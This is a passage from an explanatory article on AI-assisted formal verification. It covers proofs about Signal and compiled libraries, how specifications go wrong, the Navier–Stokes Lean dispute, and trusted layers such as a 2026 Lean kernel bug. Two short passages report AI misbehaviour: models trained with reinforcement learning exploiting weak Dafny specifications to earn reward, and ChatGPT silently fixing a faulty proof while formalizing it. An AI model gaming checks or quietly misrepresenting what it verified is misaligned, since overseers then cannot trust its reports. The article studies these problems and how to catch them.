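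This property is narrow because it doesn't cover whether a program's results are correct. The function that drops repeated numbers from a list would pass such a check, since it never crashes. Claude proved more about a few programs. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also generated an interpreter for part of Python, using Verus as the verification tool.

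The guarantee also covers only one compiled version of the library. Claude worked on machine code for RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design, while most laptops and servers run x86 or ARM code. Checking the machine code means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted for that version, but a compiler could still introduce a fault when it builds the same library for a laptop. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program in x86 code. Leip believes it is the first of its kind and says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

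### Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind set out to prove a much richer property, the security of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal, which other services such as WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. Researchers had already proved properties of the protocol's design. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proofs that connect the security of such a widely used protocol to its unmodified code. The team worked on libsignal, the reference implementation, at the level of ARM machine instructions.

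AlphaProof Code splits the work between people and agents. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the researchers and several models first turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs without further guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved statement. Afterwards, the agents reviewed the work and marked about 1 percent of it for a person to look at again.

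The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security statements and a description of how the processor behaves. At the same reading speed, the proofs would take about 250 times as long to read as the trusted part.

The project took four weeks, which is less than one person-year even if all nine of its authors worked on nothing else. Kleppmann reports that the first full proof of an operating system's core, seL4, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how the effort has changed, because the jobs were different and the AlphaProof Code team could build on earlier work verifying Signal by hand.

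*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports ten theorems about the handshake that starts a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth. Some concern *forward secrecy*, which means that past messages stay secret if a key leaks later, and *post-compromise security*, which means that protection returns after someone has temporarily broken into a device. Others concern authentication, which assures users that a message comes from the person it seems to come from.

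The theorems assume different kinds of attackers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that most of the detailed security analysis covers attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof shows that the handshake stays secret even from someone with a future quantum computer, but it is a *symbolic* proof, which assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key.

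The theorems are about a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The researchers expect the results to carry over to the phone apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. The proofs don't cover group chats, key generation, the use of several devices, or leaks through timing or power consumption. They also assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure.

The researchers found no new flaws in the parts they checked. To test whether flawed code would violate the theorems, they put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. For each bug, AlphaProof Code produced a checked proof that the altered program violated a security theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test shows that the theorems are not true of every program.

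### Proofs in place of review

Results like these support an argument that Kleppmann made in December 2025, before most of them existed. The seL4 proof needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of code. For most software, bugs would have cost the developers less than that, partly because users bear much of the cost. Once a model can write the proof, proving costs far less and makes sense for much more software.

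AI also makes proofs more necessary, since something has to check what agents write. Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at AI-generated code, "just like we don't bother looking at the machine code generated by a compiler." Leo de Moura points out that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting only the kernel, so a reader doesn't need to follow 6.5 million lines if that small program has already checked them. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that agents leave gaps in people's understanding of the programs they write, and that once writing code is fast, the remaining gains will come from making sure it is correct.

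In the 1970s, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against program proofs. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. A kernel removes the objection for the proofs themselves, because it checks the last line as thoroughly as the first. The objection still applies to the specification, which people have to read and discuss.

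Human review has a weak record, which makes the case for machine-checked proofs stronger than it would be on cost alone. Proofs should be compared with the review people actually do, not with ideal review.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, however, because source code determines everything important that a program should do, while a property such as "it does not crash" determines very little of it. Someone who relies on the proof instead of reading the code will miss problems outside the proved property that a reader would have noticed. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports several critical defects that the proofs did not catch. Its method therefore adds weaker checks after the proofs, such as comparing outputs with published correct values and testing whether the new programs can communicate with established ones like OpenSSL.

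Others who favour verification are similarly careful. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that AI has made verification mainstream and is very optimistic about it, but doesn't gain much confidence from hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people mean so many different things by the phrase. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalize one of the company's products and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. For that, someone has to decide what "correct" means for the product.

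Proofs can replace human review for checking that code meets its specification, and they are much better at this than people. A team could stop reading the code of a sorting function once it has proved that the output is in order and contains every number as often as the input did. But it would be rash to stop reading a payment system's code after proving only that it never crashes.

### What the proofs cost

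Writing proofs has become cheap in human time, but the proofs themselves have not become short.

| Project | Code covered | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| Ho and colleagues | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | 14 per line |
| Anthropic and Theorem, a typical program | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |
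| Anthropic and Theorem, one example | 391 lines of C | 630,000 | 1,600 per line |

Proofs about machine code are long partly because one line of C becomes several instructions, and the proof must describe how each one changes the processor and its memory. Nobody reads these proofs, so the main drawback of their length is the computing time they need. Google told *Wired* that AlphaProof Code is computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri sees "a long distance to go" before such methods can cover all the world's software.

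Kleppmann's test still applies, although the costs have changed. A proof is worth having when it costs less than the bugs it prevents. Libexpat reads data from strangers inside many other programs, so a single security hole in it can do enormous damage. Testing may be enough for the shop owner's discount program, because she can refund customers for its mistakes.

### Several programs at once

The proof about the loop assumed that nothing else changes *s* or *i* while the loop runs. In many real programs, something else can change the data. For example, when two customers try to buy the last jar of honey in the same second, two copies of the shop's program run at the same time. Each reads the stock count and, if it is above zero, confirms the sale and writes back a count that is one lower.

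With one read and one write for each customer, the four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one customer finishes before the other starts, and the later customer learns that the honey is gone. In the other four, both copies read "1" before either writes, so the shop sells one jar twice. A proof that considers only one copy would still be valid, because nothing goes wrong when that copy runs alone.

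With ten steps for each customer there would be 184,756 orders, so neither testing nor checking every case is practical. The usual remedy is a *lock*, which makes the second copy wait until the first has finished. The proof then needs an invariant that every program using the stock count preserves, including programs that other people wrote. Such invariants are harder to find than the one for the loop, but models can help. Some of the 16 fixes that Tolmach and Klaus discuss were for this kind of fault, and the engineer sometimes had Claude use TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once.

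### Where verified code meets the rest

A verified function usually exchanges data with code that has no proof. If the summing program's precondition is that *n* is at most 65,535, its proof does not cover a call from another part of the system with *n* = 100,000.

In February 2026, Symbolic Software and CE Labs, a company that uses formal verification, disagreed about whether faulty code in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries counted as verified. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) describes five vulnerabilities in the libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug "in the verified code". The distinction makes little difference to someone whose data passes through the libraries. A buyer of verified software should ask for a list of the functions that the proofs cover and the conditions that calling code must meet for the proofs to hold.

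A program can also differ from the simplified model used in a proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules that stop users of the Monad blockchain from incurring fees they can't pay. The engineers started the proof before anyone had written the program, and within a few weeks they found a mistake in the design, while it was still easy to fix. But this proof covered only a model of the rules, so the real C++ code could still have differed from it. The engineers later proved that the function in use behaves like the model.

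Proving the whole compiled program, as Leip did, closes many of these gaps because the proof covers everything inside the program. The remaining gap is the program's interface with the operating system and the hardware, which the proof has to describe correctly.

### Proofs that break when the code changes

Programmers often reorganize working code to make it easier to read or extend, without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested how this affects proofs. They mechanically rewrote small Lean programs from an existing benchmark in five ways, and proved in Lean that each of the 458 new versions gives the same result as the original on every input. Then they ran the old proofs, unchanged, on the new versions.

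| Change to the program | Human-written proofs that still passed | Model-written proofs that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Swap two operands, such as *a* + *b* to *b* + *a* | 18% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a condition and its two branches | 67% | 88–100% |

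Most of the failures came from how the proofs were written and had little to do with logic. Nearly all the human-written proofs begin by telling Lean to replace the function's name with its definition. After the body moves into a helper, that definition is just a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof fails because the code it needs is no longer there. The model-written proofs come from three small models trained for proving. On programs that had both a human and a model proof, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often.

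That doesn't make the models better at proofs in general. They proved only about one program in seven within five attempts, and the human-written proofs covered only 46 programs, most of them a single line long. People wrote those proofs to check the benchmark and had no reason to make them durable.

The repairs were often trivial. When a new helper function had broken a proof, Mandiga and Li tried changing a single name in the proof, which fixed 51 of 54 eligible human-written proofs and 58 of 85 model-written ones. An agent in a write-check-repair loop could presumably fix many of the rest, since the error message points to the step that failed. With tools built on SMT solvers, an irrelevant change to the code can similarly make the solver run out of time on something it used to prove.

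The checker rejects a broken proof, whereas a test suite that no longer covers the code may go on passing. But verified code takes longer to change, because each change requires another round of proving. An urgent fix may have to wait for the proof or go out without one. The Signal theorems, for instance, are about version 0.105.4 of libsignal. When Signal changes the library, someone has to compile the new version, run the proofs again and have agents repair whatever fails before the guarantee applies to it.

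## Specifications and how they go wrong

A sorting function that always returns an empty list passes any test that checks only whether the output is in order. If a specification requires only that the output be in order, a valid one-line proof can show that the function meets it.

An obvious fix is to require the output to be as long as the input. That rules out the empty list, but for the input 5, 2, 5 it still allows 1, 2, 3. Also requiring the output to contain the same distinct numbers as the input rules out 1, 2, 3 but still allows 2, 2, 5. As with the property-based test, the solution is to require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

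| Output for 5, 2, 5 | In order | Same length | Same distinct numbers | Same count of each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 2, 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2, 2, 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 2, 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 5, 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Too weak, too strong, or about the wrong thing

A specification is too weak if it accepts an output that the user would reject, as "in order" does on its own, and too strong if it rejects an output that the user would accept. For example, an author might require each number to be larger than the one before it, instead of at least as large. No output for 5, 2, 5 can then meet this requirement and contain both 5s, so no correct program will pass.

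Preconditions work the other way round. Suppose the author adds a precondition that the input contains no repeated numbers. A function that drops repeats now passes, because the proof no longer has to cover lists such as 5, 2, 5. The more a specification demands of the input, the less it promises the user. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, therefore check the two parts in opposite directions. A written specification covers what the user wants if

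wanted precondition ⇒ written precondition

written postcondition ⇒ wanted postcondition

where ⇒ means "implies". Being a list doesn't imply being a list without repeats, so the extra precondition fails the check.

Some of these mistakes are much easier to notice than others. An impossible postcondition blocks every proof, so someone will eventually investigate. A weak postcondition or a narrow precondition makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

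A specification can also describe the wrong thing. If the shop owner wants her products listed by popularity and the specification orders them by price, a program proved to meet it will list them in the wrong order every time. The proof is valid because the program matches the specification, so only the owner can notice the mistake.

### Gaming a weak specification

A model can exploit a weak specification without intending to cheat. Suppose that on a hard task, one in 1,000 of its attempts is a real solution and one in 50 is a wrong program that the specification allows. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted program will be wrong about 95 percent of the time (20 times in 21). Retrying until a proof passes would be harmless if the specification were faithful.

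Training can make such accidents routine. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write Dafny programs by rewarding them when Dafny accepted the result. The reward rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. A sound checker doesn't prevent this, because such programs do meet their specifications.

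Tan removed the tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the models revise their programs over several turns. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. The gap between 58.1 and 31.1 percent doesn't measure how much of the first result came from gaming, since both the tasks and the training method had changed. But anyone who saw only the 58.1 percent figure would have badly overestimated what the models had learned.

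### Specifications for 500 real issues

Unlike sorting, which has a textbook specification, most bug reports come without one. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents. Each task is a real issue from a Python project, with the developers' fix and hidden tests for judging new fixes.

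In one issue, matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cut off part of some histograms. The specification requires the box around the drawing to contain every point, and each of the box's four sides to touch at least one point. A program could still cut off the chart without the first requirement, or return a box far too large for the chart without the second.

The agents built each specification in four steps:

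1. An agent reads the issue, the faulty code, the developers' fix and the tests, and writes a specification.
2. It rewrites the faulty and the fixed code in a language that a verifier can handle. Ma and colleagues did this for three verifiers: Lean, Velvet (which is built on Lean) and Nagini (which checks Python).
3. The new code often calls existing functions that the fix leaves alone. The agent describes these with *axioms*, statements that the proof assumes, and runs the real functions on many inputs to look for violations.
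4. The result has to pass a series of gates. If a gate finds a counterexample, the agent revises its work.

| Gate | What has to happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The fixed code has a valid proof | The specification is too strong, or the proof is too hard |
| Discrimination | The faulty code fails | The specification allows the original bug |
| Mutation | Most copies of the fixed code with one changed operator fail | The specification misses small errors |
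| Hygiene | The proof contains no unfinished steps or forbidden features | The proof is not genuine |
| Axiom soundness | No input makes a real function violate its axiom | The proof assumes something false |
| Conformance | The rewritten code and the real code agree on at least 100,000 inputs | The proof is about a different program |
| Soundness and completeness | Models fail to find correct behaviour that the specification forbids, or wrong code that it accepts | The specification is too strong or too weak |
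| Labelled programs | Correct programs pass and faulty ones fail | The specification draws the line in the wrong place |
| Equivalence | Each step of the rewritten code matches the developers' fix | The rewriting changed the fix |
| Leakage | A model can't reconstruct the fix from the specification | The specification gives away the answer |

Models do much of this checking, and Ma and colleagues inspected only some of the specifications by hand. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the specifications are right. The method also needs a correct fix in advance, so it suits building a benchmark but can't produce a specification for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

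Some code changes can't be specified with a precondition and postcondition. The same method worked on 242 of 266 larger tasks. In 22 of the other 24, the fix changed nothing that these conditions could capture. Most of those fixes only renamed or moved code.

### What a correct specification is worth

Given only the issue and the project, Claude Opus 4.8 produced fixes that passed the hidden tests for 425 of 500 tasks (85 percent). Auditing models then looked for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the developers' own, and found them for 134. That is 32 percent of the fixes that passed. Ma and colleagues mistakenly give it as a quarter, which is the share of all 500 tasks. A few of the differences may be harmless, because the developers' fix isn't always the only acceptable one, but the tests clearly let many faulty fixes through.

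| What the agent had besides the issue and the project | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Across the three verifiers, a correct formal specification raised the success rate from 85 to 95 percent on average. About three percentage points of that gain could come just from learning where the fix belongs, which a specification also shows.

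Writing its own specification didn't help the agent. The success rate barely changed when the researchers also required a valid proof that matched the submitted fix, so proving the code was not the obstacle. But the specification the agent proved its code against often repeated its misunderstanding of the issue or covered only part of the issue.

The specification in structured English gave the best test results, but only 80 percent of the tasks also survived the auditors' search for differences from the developers' fix. With the formal specifications, requiring a proof lowered the average by less than one point. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. That comparison is not quite fair, because the auditors looked for any difference, while a proof covers only the behaviour in the specification. The English specification still helped a great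 deal, since fixes written without a specification scored 58.2 percent under the same audit.

### What models leave out

In a separate test, the agent had to write a specification using only the issue and the project, and a program that met it. Three auditing models judged each specification by majority vote. On average, 56 percent passed, from 46 percent with Nagini to 61 percent with Lean.

In 42.5 percent of cases, these specifications left out part of what the issue called for. For example, if a fix has to change how a program both reads and writes dates, a correct specification of the reading alone will accept a program that still writes them incorrectly. About 13 percent of the specifications wrongly rejected correct behaviour. Less than 4 percent accepted faulty versions of the functions they described, and less than 4 percent excluded valid inputs.

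The agent's own specification failed the audit 92 percent of the time when the agent failed to fix the issue, and 51 percent of the time when it succeeded. Bad specifications may not have caused the failed fixes, since difficult issues probably make both fixing and specifying harder. But about half the specifications failed even when the fix worked, so it is risky to treat a working program as evidence that its specification is correct.

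*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) seems at first to report much more discouraging results. The study tested six models on writing Rocq specifications for 164 short programming exercises. One exercise is to sort only the items at every third position of a list. Its specification needs three conditions: the output contains the same numbers as the input, the items at other positions stay where they were, and the selected items are in order.

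To test a specification, the researchers took correct input–output pairs, about 756 per exercise, and had a model try to prove that the specification accepted each one. They also altered the reference programs to get ten wrong outputs per exercise, which the specification should reject. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 percent of the exercises, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.2 percent.

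These percentages understate how good the specifications were. Specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed the correct examples for only 30 percent of the exercises, because the proving model often failed to find a proof even when one should have existed. The best model was close to the experts by this measure. Much of the difference between models came from how often they wrote syntactically valid Rocq, which Gemini did for 128 exercises and DeepSeek for 13.

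All 46 Gemini specifications that accepted the correct examples also passed the test for rejecting wrong ones. That fits the results of Ma and colleagues. Models can often specify one small function well, but in real software they have many more chances to leave something out.

### Theorems with the wrong statement

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no positive whole-number solutions when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, includes a two-line Lean version that covers all "natural numbers". In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

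This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 results have Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper next to a valid Lean proof could easily assume that the proof confirms the paper.

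Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines *m* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *m* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *m*, because *x* = *m*, *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *m* to 0 without warning, and Lean will then accept proofs about *m* even though no such number exists.

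Experts can usually spot a wrong statement if it is short, but many statements are long because they depend on definitions that also have to be right. Axiom Math, an AI company, has published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions that a reader would have to check to be sure what was proved. Writing a statement can be just as laborious. Tan mentions a project in which a team of expert mathematicians took a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean.

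Xena considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that says a list of groups is complete, since a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of online discussions among Lean users, describes an AI tool proving a wrongly stated lemma that a person might have found suspiciously easy. That mistake would have been found later, when the project tried to use the lemma, but no later step would expose a mistake in the final theorem.

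### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of mathematics' million-dollar problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. OpenAI's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

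Even stating the problem in Lean takes care. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a Lean user judged an earlier, mostly AI-generated statement of it to be wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes matching the Lean statement to the intended one as the crucial step that people must still do. In the dispute that followed, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is proved but object to treating the Lean code as confirmation of the argument in OpenAI's written paper.

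They illustrate the difference with a school-level claim, that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. For *x* = 0, the faulty formula gives −1, while *p*(0) is 1. ChatGPT quietly corrected the factors and returned a valid Lean proof. The claim was now certain, but the written proof was as wrong as before.

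They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version uses *m* + 5, so it is slightly weaker. A later bound on a term involving pressure has a different form in Lean and is proved differently. Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say that it is. The mismatches also don't weaken the theorem, which has its own proof in Lean.

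Whether this matters depends on what the reader needs. The checker has accepted the Lean code, so someone who relies only on the theorem can ignore the written proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code for it, and someone who wants to understand why fluids break down needs the paper's explanation to be correct, which the checker hasn't verified.

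### What the impossibility argument shows

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics into Lean with perfect reliability. Such a translator would always either give a faithful translation or report that none exists. In their view, a passage about "the smallest *m* for which this equation has no solution" has no faithful translation if there is no such *m*, so the translator must find out whether *m* exists.

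No program can always do this for complicated enough equations. Even a machine that could always answer Turing's question of whether a program ever stops could not solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues then build an endless sequence of similar definitions, each harder than the last.

This rules out a translator that is always right and always answers. It puts a much weaker limit on useful translators, which can decline difficult cases, much as a sound program analyser gives up on some correct programs. The argument also depends on what counts as faithful. A translator could turn "the smallest such *m*" into "there is a smallest such *m*, and…" without knowing whether *m* exists. That version makes the hidden assumption explicit, and nobody can prove it if *m* doesn't exist.

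Actual failures are better evidence that translation is unreliable. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. In its paper, Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked through those statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful.

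### Can people check a specification?

If models can't reliably judge specifications, people have to do it. Researchers have tested how well people read *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications for robots playing capture the flag. For each specification, participants could answer that it was valid, meaning every plan that met it would win the game, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

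Most of the errors were in the dangerous direction, because participants tended to approve specifications and did worst on those that allowed the robots to lose. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the formulas translated into English, but the translation did not significantly change their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when the question was about all plans.

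Simpler questions produce better results. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short formulas about coloured lights into English, and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Errors reading formulas | Errors writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

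The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Without "always" in front, the formula for "if red is on, it will be on again three steps later" covers only the first moment. Many people also misread "red until green". In this logic it means green must eventually come on, but half of the larger group of students thought red could stay on forever. The idea for the study came from a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and the audience missed it despite knowing something about the subject.

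These studies used temporal logic, which may be harder to read than a specification for sorting. Siu and colleagues also describe an experiment with Z, another formal language. Students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, but incomplete operations only 63 percent of the time.

### Is a specification easier to read than the code?

Much of the case for replacing code review with proofs depends on the answer being yes. None of these experiments gave people the code for the same task, so they can't answer the question. But they give reason to doubt that people will correctly understand a short, precise formula.

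How much reading a proved specification saves probably depends on the kind of program. It saves a lot when a program does something simple in a complicated way. A fast sorting routine, for example, may be hard to follow, but two conditions describe its result. In ordinary business software, the rules themselves are complicated. The shop's discounts, taxes and returns each need a condition, so a specification that covers them all may be as long as the program. In the matplotlib example, the specification is already about as long as the loop that implements it.

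Specifications also change less often than code, so a team can check one carefully and then let agents rewrite the program every week. This is worthwhile only if the team has a better way to check the specification than just reading it.

### Testing a specification

Like a program, a specification can be tested. Suppose a model formalizes the shop owner's discount like this, where *t* is the order total in dollars:

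if *t* > 100, then the charge is 0.9 × *t*

**Examples.** The owner lists a few orders with the charges she expects, and the checker compares them with the specification. An order of $120 should cost $108, which matches the specification. An order of $80 should cost $80, but the specification allows any charge. It needs a second line: if *t* ≤ 100, the charge is *t*. Listing wrong charges is just as useful, because a specification that allows a charge of $0 on an $80 order is clearly too weak.

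**Known-bad versions.** The specification should reject any earlier version of the program that had a known fault. Ma and colleagues required this for all 500 issues. The test takes little effort and is directly relevant, but it covers only faults that people have already found.

**Mutants.** A tool takes a correct program, makes one small change at a time, and tries to prove that each altered copy, or mutant, meets the specification. With only the first line of the specification, changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the proof fail, as it should. But the proof still succeeds after changing "more than $100" to "at least $100", or after making small orders free. Adding the missing line to the specification makes both of those proofs fail. Some mutants should pass, though. In the matplotlib program, replacing "less than" with "at most" in the search for the smallest value doesn't change the result, so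 a good specification has to accept that mutant.

**Adversarial auditors.** Mutants stay close to the original program, so they may miss anything its author never considered. An auditing model can search more widely. One auditor tries to write a bad program that the specification accepts, and another looks for a good one that it rejects. The first might submit a program that charges the right amount and then sets the stock of honey to zero, which would show that the specification doesn't cover stock. An auditor's opinion shouldn't count for much by itself, as Meta's textbooks show. Ma and colleagues required their auditors to produce concrete counterexamples, and reran the verifier or the real code to confirm them. Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that none exists.

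**Translation back into plain language.** A model that hasn't seen the original request describes the specification in English, and the owner compares this description with what she wanted, much as she would check an agent's plan. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation can also be wrong, and participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better with English. Showing her examples calculated from the formal specification is safer, especially examples where two readings of her request give different results. For an order that is $95 before tax and $102 after, she only has to say whether the customer gets the discount.

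When more is at stake, experts should also read the specification, as they did for every security statement in the AlphaProof Code project. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is right, because people tend to approve a single one too readily. They also suggest training reviewers more like auditors, who learn to look for ways around a rule.

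## What must still be trusted after a proof is accepted

Suppose the shop owner has tested the specification of her discount program, and it is now faithful to what she wants. A model has written the program in Lean, and Lean has accepted a proof that the program meets the specification. Customers could still pay the wrong price, because the guarantee also depends on everything between the proof and the till.

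| Layer | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Axioms | A false assumption makes a wrong program provable |
| Kernel | The checker accepts an invalid proof |
| Compiler | The machine code discounts orders of exactly $100, although the source code doesn't |
| Runtime library | A strange input makes the program write over its own memory |
| Operating system and hardware | The program charges the right price but leaks the customer's card number |
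| Build | The till runs last month's version, which nobody proved |

### Axioms

One false axiom can make a proof worthless. Suppose a program should charge $108 for a $120 order but charges nothing. If someone adds the axiom 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 108 gives 0 = 108, so they can prove that the program charges the right amount.

Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians would accept. They are, roughly, that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that equivalent objects (such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4) can count as one object, and that one can always pick a member from a collection that isn't empty. The placeholder "sorry" relies on another axiom, which "can be used to prove anything", according to Lean's reference manual. A few more axioms mark proofs that use the result of running compiled code, and those proofs depend on the whole compiler as well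 as the kernel.

Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can reject a proof that uses any axiom beyond the standard three. The list can change even if the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof that used two axioms under one release of Lean and three under the next, because the newer release looked up a supporting fact that had a different proof. The extra axiom was a standard one, so the change was harmless.

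Lean's standard axioms could in principle contradict each other. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when ordinary set theory, extended with the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist, is free of them too. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) proves that Lean and this extended set theory can also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean's axioms are therefore about as safe as the foundations that mathematicians already use.

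### The kernel bug of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, just as it would from 0 = 1.

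A missing check caused the bug, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new kinds of data, including nested ones, such as a folder that contains a list of folders. The kernel turns a nested definition into a simpler helper definition and checks the helper. Some definitions take a parameter that their contents never mention, and the helper left these parameters out. The kernel therefore didn't check what a user had supplied for them, and an invalid expression there could make it accept a proof of anything.

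Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. The kernel now checks those parameters, and a further change makes it confirm that they behave as parameters should.

An ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's format, catches the invalid expression. Kumar's disproof used *metaprogramming*, code that builds pieces of a proof and passes them straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting this feature, but de Moura calls that misguided because an attacker could also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own.

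### Second checkers

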